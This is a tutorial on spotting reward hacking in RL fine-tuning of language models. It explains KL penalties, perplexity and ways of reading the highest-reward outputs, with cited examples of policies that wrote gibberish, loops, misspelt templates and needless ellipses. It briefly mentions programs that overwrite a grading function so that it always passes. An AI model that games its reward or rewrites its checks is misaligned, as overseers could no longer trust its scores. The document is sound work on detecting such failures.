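# Detecting reward hacking in RL fine-tuning from high-reward outputs and base-model perplexity

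## Rewards, the KL penalty and perplexity

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model writes text, a program or a person's preferences determine its score, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Developers use it to turn raw text predictors into chat assistants and to make models better at mathematics and programming. The score, or reward, is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can learn to raise it without writing anything better. In bad cases, the model outputs just a string of symbols or the same phrase over and over.

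An easy way to check for this failure is to read the highest-reward outputs and measure how improbable they are under a language model that never went through the RL. Good answers are usually fairly probable as text, so a top-reward output that is extremely improbable is suspicious.

### The training loop

RL researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. It starts as a *base model*, a network that has only learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Most developers then train it on example instructions and answers before RL begins. They keep a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of RL, called the *reference model*. The reference model usually differs from the base model, but they are the same network if RL runs directly on the base model.

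In each episode of RL fine-tuning, a program draws a prompt from a dataset and the policy samples an output one token at a time. A reward function then gives the whole output a single number. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of better-than-expected outputs more probable and those of worse ones less probable, and the updated policy takes the next prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two million such episodes on GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study that set the pattern for many later studies. In their simplest tasks, the policy was given a few dozen tokens from a book and generated 24 more.

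The policy gets no examples of good outputs, only a single reward for each output, and that reward does not show which tokens contributed to it. Training therefore reinforces a stray symbol in a high-scoring output as much as the words around it.

### Reward models and verifiable rewards

A *reward model* is a network trained on human or AI preferences to score text. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of the same passage, asked which was best, and trained a network to give that one the highest score. Five thousand comparisons were enough to teach a style; for summarisation they used 60,000. Later work mostly uses pairs. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formula, which uses only the gap between the two scores and passes it through a logistic curve. An output that scores 3.0 against a rival's 1.2 has a predicted 86 per cent chance of being preferred.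 This training does not determine what score a row of punctuation marks should get unless labellers are shown one.

A *verifiable reward* comes from a program. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, which has no single right wording, so a reward model has to judge how clear and helpful the explanation is. The other asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and a short script can extract the final number from the output and compare it with 77. A wrong number is unlikely to pass this check, but the script doesn't check anything the policy wrote before the number.

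Reward models are reliable only on text similar to what they were trained on. The first labels in the 2019 experiments compared samples from the starting model, which were all more or less English. As RL changes the policy, its outputs become less like those samples, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Some of the unfamiliar text is likely to be worthless but score highly, and RL can find it because it searches for high scores.

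One remedy is to keep labelling the policy's new outputs during training. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71 per cent of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the starting model's samples. On the style tasks, the extra labels made little difference. Reward scores are noisy even for outputs similar to the starting model's. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another only about 60 per cent of the time.

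### Three names for things going wrong

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting it, includes both answers that pile up keywords and formatting to score well with a grader and programs that overwrite the grading function so that it always returns a pass.

*Over-optimisation* describes a whole run in which training against an imperfect reward continues past the point where true quality begins to fall. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may also score very well on new prompts, because the flaw is in the reward itself. Testing on held-out prompts therefore offers no protection if the same reward is used to score the outputs.

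*Degenerate text* is output that no longer works as language, such as gibberish, loops, or the same template for every prompt. Lambert lists repeated text, language switching and excessive special characters among the signs of a run "off the rails". The problem can affect only a few characters. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes a story by a model whose reward came from its own grading. Where the story should say how many years a reporter has covered small-town oddities, it has two underscores, a plus sign and a hash, though the surrounding prose is good. The same kind of training raised a score for repeated word sequences from 11.51 to 13.58.

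Reward hacking can produce degenerate text, but a policy can also learn a *fluent exploit*, which games the reward in natural-looking prose. Searching for outputs with high base-model perplexity will not detect such an exploit.

### Scoring a sentence by hand

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is usually tiny, so people add logarithms instead. A *token log-probability* is the logarithm of one token's probability, which is never above zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability, and 4.6 nats is a factor of about 100.

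The *scoring model* is whichever frozen model provides the probabilities used to compute perplexity. In the example below, it is the base model, which is also the reference model. The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability under base model | Negative log (nats) | Probability under policy | Negative log (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
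| cat | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| down | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Under the base model, the average is 9.21 / 4 = 2.30 nats, so the perplexity is 10. A model choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. If "down" is replaced with a stray symbol that has a base-model probability of 0.00001, the sum rises to 18.42 nats, the average to 4.61, and the perplexity to 100.

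We can compute two more quantities from the policy's columns. *Policy entropy* is the average negative log-probability per token that the policy assigns to its own samples. If the policy wrote the example sentence, it would contribute 4.61 / 4 = 1.15 nats to that average. Low entropy means that the policy writes nearly the same thing each time.

*KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Each output sampled from the policy has a log-ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that output to the reference model's. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over many such outputs. In the example, the policy gives the sentence 100 times the probability that the reference model does, so the log-ratio is 4.6 nats, the difference between the two sums in the table. Because the outputs come from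 the policy, the KL divergence grows when the policy often produces text that the reference model would hardly ever produce.

### The objective

Ziegler and colleagues did not train on the reward model's score alone. They used a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the output, and ρ(y|x) is the reference model's probability. The logarithm is the log-ratio from the worked example, and its average over the policy's samples is the KL divergence. The *KL coefficient* β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the sentence about the cat is 0.46. Since the researchers had scaled their reward model to a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's outputs, that would be nearly half a standard deviation.

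Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. An output that is less probable than another under the reference model therefore becomes the more probable of the two when its advantage in reward exceeds β times the gap in their log-probabilities, measured in nats. If a string of gibberish is 100 nats less probable under the reference model than a sensible answer, it needs 10 extra units of reward to become equally probable at β = 0.1, but only 0.1 units at β = 0.001. When β is zero, the KL term vanishes and, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective makes no reference to the starting model.

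Real runs do not reach that ideal policy, because training is finite and the policy learns only from outputs it samples. It has to sample the gibberish before RL can reinforce it. A weak penalty (a small or zero β) therefore allows degenerate text but does not guarantee it.

The 2019 paper gives several purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, since it penalizes a policy for concentrating its probability on a few outputs. It also keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) repeats the second reason and adds that in this range "language quality is known to be reasonable."

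The penalty's remaining purpose was specific to the style tasks. Labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. They wrote that, without a constraint, a sentiment reward would lead to incoherent text. Lowering β in such a set-up therefore weakens the only term that favours readable English.

In some experiments, a controller adjusted β during training instead of β being fixed in advance, because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. The controller changed β by at most 2 per cent per step to hold the divergence at a target, which was 8 nats in one experiment.

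### Who still uses the penalty

Most RL fine-tuning with reward models includes a KL penalty towards a reference model, which the November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook describes as the most popular way to restrain RL from human feedback. Developers have largely stopped using a controller to adjust the penalty's coefficient, β. In *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course on the same material, Lambert reports that they have returned to a small fixed β, and cites the value of 0.05 in the open-source library open-instruct.

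With verifiable rewards, many developers have dropped the KL penalty. The textbook attributes this to longer runs and to these rewards being less prone to over-optimisation, and it names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 as examples. The lecture gives more recent ones, including GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3, which have no reference model. Lambert and colleagues tested the penalty on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0.

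Bista, by contrast, writes that developers usually train reasoning models with a KL penalty, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses one with a weight of 0.001 on school mathematics problems. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because at that weight the penalty on the cat sentence would be 0.0046, less than half a per cent of a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

The value of β does not determine whether a run is sound. Lambert shows a run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, trained directly from the base model with β = 0, in which the reward climbed for about a million episodes while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. He calls that a healthy shape. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports runs in which another language model graded the outputs, with KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and with no penalty. Evaluation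 by a stronger judge revealed similar reward hacking in every policy.

The choice of reference model for the KL penalty also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes resets, which replace the reference model with a later version of the policy partway through training. Resets worked better than either a fixed β or one that shrank on a schedule. In some experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* penalises distance from the policy that generated the current batch of outputs. Both kinds of reference change with the policy, so KL could stay low even as the text gets worse. A low KL in such a run therefore can't replace scoring the outputs under a model that has had no RL.

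## What policies write when the KL penalty is weak

Policies trained with a weak KL penalty have written strings of adverbs, phrases that repeat until the output ends, and summaries that all contain the same spelling mistakes. Most of these texts earned high rewards, so sorting a run's outputs by reward puts them at the top. The mathematics of the penalty partly explains why policies write such texts, and the data behind each reward explains the rest.

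### Why a weak penalty favours strange text

Written as a formula, the best possible policy that Lambert derives for the KL-penalised objective is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward. When β is small, even a slight difference in reward counts as very strong evidence.

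Suppose that outputs are 24 tokens long, as in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues. In this invented example, a fluent sentence has a log-probability of −60 nats under the reference model and a reward of 2, while a gibberish output has a log-probability of −180 nats and a reward of 8. With the reference model as the scoring model, their perplexities are about 12 and 1,800. The logarithm of each output's weight in the formula is log ρ + r/β, leaving out the Z term because it is the same for both.

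| β | Log-weight of the fluent sentence | Log-weight of the gibberish | More probable under π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −40 | −100 | Fluent, by 60 nats |
| 0.05 | −20 | −20 | Equal |
| 0.04 | −10 | 20 | Gibberish, by 30 nats |
| 0.01 | 140 | 620 | Gibberish, by 480 nats |

The gibberish and the fluent sentence are equally probable at β = 6/120 = 0.05, the gap in reward divided by the gap in log-probability. Lowering β to 0.04 makes the gibberish about ten trillion times as probable as the fluent sentence. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives 0.04 as the default for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular RL algorithm that samples several outputs for each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

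This compares only two strings, but there are very many fluent sentences of 24 tokens. Suppose nearly all of the reference model's probability is on fluent sentences with a reward of 2, and only one gibberish string scores 8. The fluent sentences then have a combined log-weight of about 2/β, and the gibberish string outweighs them all only when β is below 6/180, or about 0.033. In a real run, the threshold would be lower if some fluent sentences scored above 2, and higher if more gibberish strings had high scores.

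It is hard to measure how close a real run is to the ideal policy for its β. Ziegler's team estimated the ideal policy's score by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). This was practical only at low KL divergences, because a string with a log-probability of −180 will never turn up in such a sample. Their trained policies were still well short of the ideal after two million episodes, and more training closed most of the gap. A run can therefore look fine for a long time even if the ideal policy for its β writes gibberish.

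*Copying Is Not Grounding* raises an objection to fixing this with a larger β. The formula gives more weight to whatever raises the reward at every β above zero, so a stronger penalty shrinks the shortcut and the genuine improvement together. This is a good argument about that paper's shortcuts, which include copying sentences from source passages, because a copied sentence is ordinary English and the reference model probably doesn't give it a much lower probability than an original one. The argument is weaker for gibberish, where the log-probability gap is more than 100 nats. In the example, raising β from 0.04 to 0.1 changes the odds from e³⁰ in favour of the gibberish to e⁶⁰ against it.

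At β = 0 the formula no longer applies, and the average reward is highest when the policy writes the highest-scoring output for a prompt every time. If several outputs tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is equally good. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this *distribution collapse* in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Because the objective doesn't reward variety, even a perfect reward would lead to one answer per prompt, and with a flawed reward that answer may well be nonsense.

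*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that, in RL generally, maximising expected reward drives the policy towards collapse. A KL penalty only counteracts this, so it needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that the more common an outcome is, the less reward it gets each time it appears. The KL penalty then only has to keep the policy near the reference model, not prevent collapse.

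### The same gibberish for every prompt

The best-known samples come from a sentiment experiment in the 2019 paper. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to predict whether a review was positive, and used its log-odds as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued passages from novels like this:

"! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

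The policy wrote this after passages about a woman's love for a man, somebody's outfit, and an aircraft that had exploded. The paper prints two samples for each passage, and all six are identical. The mean reward was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97 per cent probability of a positive review under the classifier.

This is probably because the classifier had learned from real reviews to associate exclamation marks and words like "easily" with satisfied customers. Nearly all of those reviews, good or bad, would have been recognisable English, so the classifier was not trained to give a low score to text without any grammar.

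With the penalty, the policy trained on the same reward wrote continuations such as "He was a real hero to the people in town." The text was still English, but it wasn't good, because the policy then repeated that he was a real hero.

Replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus, with a target of 30 nats per output (1.25 per token), produced varied samples, but they were still gibberish. Most included the words "Love this ride instantly", often followed by "tightly", and the mean reward was again about +8.0.

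We can see why the bonus failed by splitting the KL divergence into two parts:

KL(π, ρ) = −H(π) − E[log ρ(y|x)]

H(π) is the policy's entropy over whole outputs, and E is an average over the policy's samples. An entropy bonus replaces only the first term. The second term is the average negative log-probability, in nats, that the reference model assigns to the policy's text. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the logarithm of the text's perplexity under the reference model. So a perplexity check measures the term that keeps the policy writing English, as long as the reference model does the scoring. Because entropy is a separate term, normal policy entropy is not evidence that the text is normal.

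A bug in the same project shows what happens when the penalty works but the reward is wrong. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have led to incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The policy therefore stayed close to natural language while training pushed it towards the text labellers liked least. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Reading the outputs would have exposed the problem at once, but a perplexity score might not have.

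### One misspelt template

A second set of samples is less obviously broken. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To see how far they could push a reward model, they trained a range of policies against an earlier version of it with different values of β. The most extreme samples they print come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats. One post was about a landlord who had left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month. The policy's summary begins:

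"landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

Other summaries, including ones about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and a girlfriend's ex, have nearly the same structure. Someone "stubbornly" does something, often despite a "compromise offer", with three question marks. This is "negatively effecting" some part of life, "thoght wise". The writer wants to change somebody's behaviour and ends with "pls halp".

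Unlike Ziegler's gibberish, these summaries depend on the prompt. Stiennon and colleagues describe them as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still give the rough gist of the post. The policy probably kept to the subject because the reward model would have given a low score to a summary that ignored the post. When the team swapped people's roles in summaries, the smaller reward model scored the correct version higher 92.9 per cent of the time and the larger one 97.2 per cent.

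The reason "postponees" helped is less clear. The paper doesn't give rewards for individual samples, though the reward model rated heavily optimised policies far more favourably than the labellers did. A preference for length may be part of the reason. When human editors had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people. The misspellings may have appeared simply because the reward model had rarely seen such text and happened to score it highly.

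A divergence of 250 nats is very large for such short texts. For a summary of about 50 tokens, that is 5 nats per token, so the policy makes its typical token about 150 times as probable as the reference model does. Ziegler's sentiment policies, with a target of 10 nats for 24 tokens, averaged about 0.4 nats per token.

The template becomes obvious only when a reader compares several outputs for different prompts. One of these summaries on its own might look like an imitation of a careless Reddit user.

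### Small flaws in the training data

A pattern that a policy overuses can often be traced to the reward's training data. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways this happens. Annotators may wrongly mark a bad pattern as good, a pattern may happen to occur mostly in good examples, or the data may hardly contain the pattern, so its score is arbitrary.

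They demonstrated the first with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a grid is valid. They trained their reward model on a million grids, of which 500 were invalid but labelled valid. All 500 ended in a 7. After RL, around 85 per cent of the policy's grids ended in a 7, compared with 0.1 per cent of the correct solutions. The mean reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15 per cent of the grids were valid. Mislabelling 0.05 per cent of the data was enough to ruin the policy, even though the reward model was 99.3 per cent accurate on held-out data.

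**Ellipses and stray words.** For the second kind of flaw, Pang's team trained a Chinese-to-English translation model with a reward for each token, based on whether experts would mark that token as an error. Experts had reasonably marked 98.3 per cent of ellipses as free of error. During RL, the model came to use "..." in more than three quarters of its translations, and each ellipsis earned close to the maximum reward of 1. BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0 in these runs, compared with 23.1 before RL.

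In another run, the favoured token was "conduct". It made up 0.01 per cent of the tokens in the data, and about 95 per cent of its occurrences had no error. One translation about parents complaining on Facebook ends "the many persons have been able to conduct attention". A third run overused "in accordance with". The researchers suspected that suppressing one such token would lead the policy to another, perhaps one harder to notice.

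The KL coefficient in these translation runs was 0.1, which is not especially weak, but a small insertion can still raise the reward by more than the penalty. If the reference model gives an ellipsis a one-in-a-thousand chance at some point in a sentence, always writing one there adds 6.9 nats of KL, for a penalty of 0.69 units of reward. The ellipsis adds nearly 1 unit. Whether a penalty is weak therefore depends on the size of the reward and on how many tokens the policy has to change to get it.

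**Loops and near-empty outputs.** The third kind of flaw produced loops. Pang and colleagues used BLEURT, a neural network that scores translations, as the reward for German-to-English translation. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40 per cent of their three-token sequences were repeats. As training went on, translations of long passages became more repetitive. One highly repetitive translation starts with foster children in fiction and ends by repeating variations on "and then, you know,". Among the long passages, highly repetitive translations had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, and those with little repetition averaged 42.3, so the loops didn't lower the score, though they may not have been what raised it.

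A similar gap in the data led to nearly empty summaries. The reward was a classifier that scored whether a summary was faithful to a set of articles, and the shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After RL, more than 90 per cent of the policy's summaries had at most two tokens, which leaves little room for an unfaithful claim.

**Apologies, exclamation marks and emojis.** Newer chat models show the same behaviour. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy apologised more and more until the run collapsed. The paper gives no transcript or figures for this case. Labellers plausibly liked apologies because an assistant that has made a mistake ought to apologise, and a reward model could easily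 learn to reward apologies even when there was no mistake. The paper also lists emojis, markdown formatting, particular word sequences and length among the patterns that policies exploit. Added length usually leaves the text readable.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a guide for users of the company's RL library, likewise warns of outputs full of exclamation marks or emojis when there is no KL penalty. It also describes how the penalty itself can fail when sampling is limited to the few most probable tokens. The policy can then spread its probability thinly over the whole vocabulary while the sampler still picks sensible tokens. If a chosen token has a probability of 0.1 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference model, its log-ratio is −1.39. Subtracting this negative number raises the reward. At β = 0.1, 24 such tokens would add about 3.3 units without any improvement in the text. A persistently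 negative KL estimate is therefore a reason to check the sampler before interpreting the outputs.

### Collapse without a high reward

Some degenerate outputs do not earn a high reward. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, an undated blog post, describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write 20-character summaries of Reddit posts. The KL coefficient β was 0.001, and the reward was minus the difference between an output's length and 20, so it did not depend on the content. Any 20 characters would have earned the maximum reward, but the policy filled its outputs with random numbers until they reached the limit of 256 tokens.

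By the post's formula, a 256-character output has a reward of −236, while the best possible reward is 0. The policy got stuck there because GRPO uses only relative rewards. It sampled eight outputs per prompt and converted each reward into an advantage, which is the reward's distance from the group's average in standard deviations. Once all eight outputs were equally long, every advantage was zero, and the reward no longer affected training. The policy reached this point in less than a hundredth of a pass through the dataset.

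The title calls this reward hacking, but "collapse" is a better word for it. An inspector could still detect it by reading the highest-reward outputs, because all the outputs in such a run are nonsense. The KL divergence shot up during the collapse, but soon fell to around 0.05 and stayed there, because the penalty was the only thing left to optimise. Someone who looked only at the later readings would have seen nothing unusual.

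A policy can also get stuck on refusing to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The policy answers with probability σ(v), where v is a learned number and σ is the logistic function. If the starting model answers nearly everything and loses points on average, training pushes v down. The KL penalty pulls it back towards its starting value v₀ with a force proportional to

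σ′(v) · (v − v₀)

The slope σ′(v) shrinks towards zero as v falls, so the penalty's pull becomes weak once the policy has moved far from the starting model, whatever the value of β. If v₀ = 3, the starting model answers 95 per cent of questions. The size of the pull is 0.75 when v has dropped to 0, but only 0.022 at v = −6, when the policy answers about one question in 400. The reward's gradient also shrinks in proportion to σ′(v), so the policy may go on declining questions that it could have answered correctly.

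Sometimes the collapse affects only the end of the output. Some developers train without correct answers and reward an output when its final answer matches the majority of the samples for that prompt. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that a policy can get the full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong, with little increase in the KL penalty. In the form the paper analyses, each token adds φ = r − log r − 1 to the penalty before it is multiplied by β, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the policy becomes certain of a token that had a probability of 0.1, that token adds 1.4. Three such tokens in an answer add 4.2, which reduces the reward by 0.17 at β = 0.04. Making 300 tokens of reasoning equally rigid would reduce it by 16.8, far more than a reward of 1 could offset. So we should expect varied reasoning followed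 by an answer that never changes.

### What has changed since the early cases

Reward models are now much larger than the 2019 classifier, but they still give high scores to some very bad text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train a policy to look for such text. The policy found low-quality responses that were unlike the reward model's training data but still scored highly, even with Nemotron 340B, one of the largest reward models at the time. Adding these responses to the training data made the reward models more robust and RL more stable. The title of *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) suggests that research on the most extreme cases continues.

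The bigger change is the spread of verifiable rewards, which give no credit for a string of positive adverbs. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO without a KL penalty. Training remained stable, and the model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 54.0, close to the result with the penalty. This shows that setting β = 0 doesn't necessarily produce gibberish, although it is only one small model and the terminal agent TMax did suffer collapses.

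Outputs are also usually much longer than 24 tokens. Suppose that gibberish adds 5 nats more per token to the KL divergence than good text does and gains 6 units of reward, as in the first example. In a 1,000-token output, complete gibberish adds an extra 5,000 nats, so it is worthwhile only if β is below 0.0012. A strange phrase of five tokens adds only 25 nats, so if it brings the same gain, it is worthwhile at any β below 0.24. Long outputs are therefore more likely to contain a patch of nonsense than to be nonsense throughout, as with the symbols in the otherwise well-written story from *Rubric Curriculum RL*. An average over the whole output can hide such a patch.

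Exploits written in good prose incur an even smaller KL penalty, because the reference model already assigns the text high probability. This may be why changing the KL weight made so little difference in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. When a capable language model supplies the reward, the top-ranked texts may look nothing like the 2019 samples.

### Patterns to recognise

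The samples below come from real runs. Several fit more than one pattern. For example, Ziegler's gibberish is a token salad, and it is the same for every prompt.

| Pattern | Sample | Source | Reward | Likely reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token salad | "Love this ride instantly tightly" | Ziegler and colleagues | Mean of about +8.0 (99.97% positive) | Words from happy reviews raised the score, and missing grammar did not lower it |
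| Loops | "and then, you know," with variations | Pang and colleagues | Average of 42.7 for highly repetitive translations, 42.3 for those with little repetition | The reward's training data contained almost no loops |
| Punctuation and emoji | "..." | Pang and colleagues | Close to the maximum of 1 per ellipsis | Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error |
| One template for all prompts | "negatively effecting", "thoght wise", "pls halp" | Stiennon and colleagues | Predicted quality far above the labellers' judgement | Unfamiliar text, and perhaps a preference for length |
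| Stock phrases | "have been able to conduct attention" | Pang and colleagues | High score for the token "conduct" | About 95% of its occurrences in the data had no error |
| Collapse to one output | "! These These These sound flowed instantly" | Ziegler and colleagues | Mean of about +8.0 | Without a penalty, repeating the best-scoring output gives the highest average reward |

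## Sampling and reading the highest-reward outputs

Most of the samples in the table above look wrong to anyone who reads them, but people supervising a run mostly watch averages. Hugging Face recommends checking the mean reward and the KL divergence first, and keeping the KL between 0 and 10 nats, but both numbers can look good while the policy is producing gibberish.

### What averages hide

Suppose that a policy behaves exactly like the reference model, except that once in every thousand outputs it writes one particular string of gibberish. The reference model gives this string a log-probability of −100 nats, and the reward model gives it 10,000 units more than it deserves. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, provide an approximation for the KL divergence of such a policy:

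KL ≈ α log(α/q)

Here α is how often the policy writes the string, and q is the string's probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is 0.001 × (−6.9 + 100), or about 0.09 nats, while the mean reward rises by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The KL penalty is less than 0.01 at β = 0.1, and only about 9 even at β = 100. On the training graphs, this would look like a very good run, with a large gain in reward for almost no KL. The median reward would hardly move, but ranking the outputs by reward would put the string first.

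Those numbers are extreme, but Kwa and colleagues prove a general result for reference models whose rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For any such model, any target reward, and any limit on KL, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

For example, a policy that gets a reward of about t in a fraction 10/t of its outputs adds about 10 to its mean reward. If the reference model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.02 nats at t = 10,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000, so rarer and more extreme hacks require less divergence. If the chance is e^(−t) instead, the divergence is about 10 nats at both values.

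The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the catastrophic case, reward grows without limit while true quality stays no better than the reference model's.

Real reward models may not behave this badly. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the rewards looked light-tailed in most tests. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring one they found got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats. A policy that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 units of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it could have missed worse ones. A verifiable reward that is always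 0 or 1 cannot have a heavy tail.

Averages can mislead even without heavy tails. If 1 per cent of outputs contain an exploit that adds 3 units of reward, the mean rises by 0.03, which is easy to mistake for noise. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a 7-billion-parameter chat model's rewards gradually developed a long tail during training. The loss converged normally and the rewards rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found a matching improvement in the responses. A histogram of rewards at each checkpoint would show a tail like this.

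### Choosing prompts and sampling

The inspector should choose a set of prompts before training starts and use it throughout, so that differences between checkpoints come from the policy, not the prompts. The set should cover every kind of prompt used in training, because a policy may have learned an exploit for only one kind. For a small experiment, walkinglabs' *Extended Practice*, a page from an online course, suggests 50 to 200 prompts. Sampling eight outputs for each of 200 prompts gives 1,600 outputs, enough for about an 80 per cent chance of seeing a string that the policy writes once in a thousand outputs.

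The policy and the reference model need the same temperature, length limit and prompt format, or a difference in settings can look like an effect of RL. It makes sense to use the training settings, since the policy learned from outputs sampled that way. For RL, Hugging Face advises turning off top-k and nucleus sampling, which discard improbable tokens. The inspector should do the same, because a token with a probability of 0.001 will probably never appear if the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens that make up 95 per cent of the total probability.

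The reader should see the full text of each output, including any stray symbols. Hugging Face points out that post-processing bugs and truncation from length limits are hard to see in metrics but obvious in the outputs. If the display shortens long outputs, it should mark the cut so that the reader doesn't attribute it to the policy.

### Ranking

The ranking should use the reward before the KL penalty. The 24-token gibberish from the earlier example had a reward of 8 and a log-probability of −180 under the reference model. If the policy now writes it half the time, its log-ratio is about 179 nats. At β = 0.1, its penalised reward is about −10, so the worst text in the run would be at the bottom of the list.

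Outputs are worth ranking both overall and within each prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the usual way of training a reward model fixes only the gaps between scores, not their absolute values. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the gaps between them unchanged, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Suppose that thank-you notes score between 5 and 6, ordinary answers to a tax question score between −1 and 1, and a hacked answer to the tax question scores 3. The hacked answer ranks below every thank-you note overall, but first among the answers to its own prompt.

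An inspector learns very little from ranking outputs within a prompt if all eight contain the same exploit. These outputs may rise to the top when outputs from all prompts are ranked together, either by raw reward or by reward minus the reference model's average reward for the same prompt.

The top few per cent of either ranking form the *high-reward slice*. With a pass-or-fail reward, the slice is every output that passed, and the inspector has to sample from it at random. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the model must convert six digits into a string of twelve, but the verifier checks only the last two. Correct answers and hacks get the same reward, so no ranking by reward can separate them.

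### Reading without labels

The reader needs the high-reward slice, a random sample of the policy's outputs, and the reference model's outputs for the same prompts. Suppose every output in the slice ends with an offer of further help. If few of the random outputs do, the reward probably favours the offer and the policy is still learning to make it. If nearly all the random outputs include the offer but the reference outputs don't, the policy has already learned to make it during RL. If the reference outputs include it too, the model was making the offer before RL.

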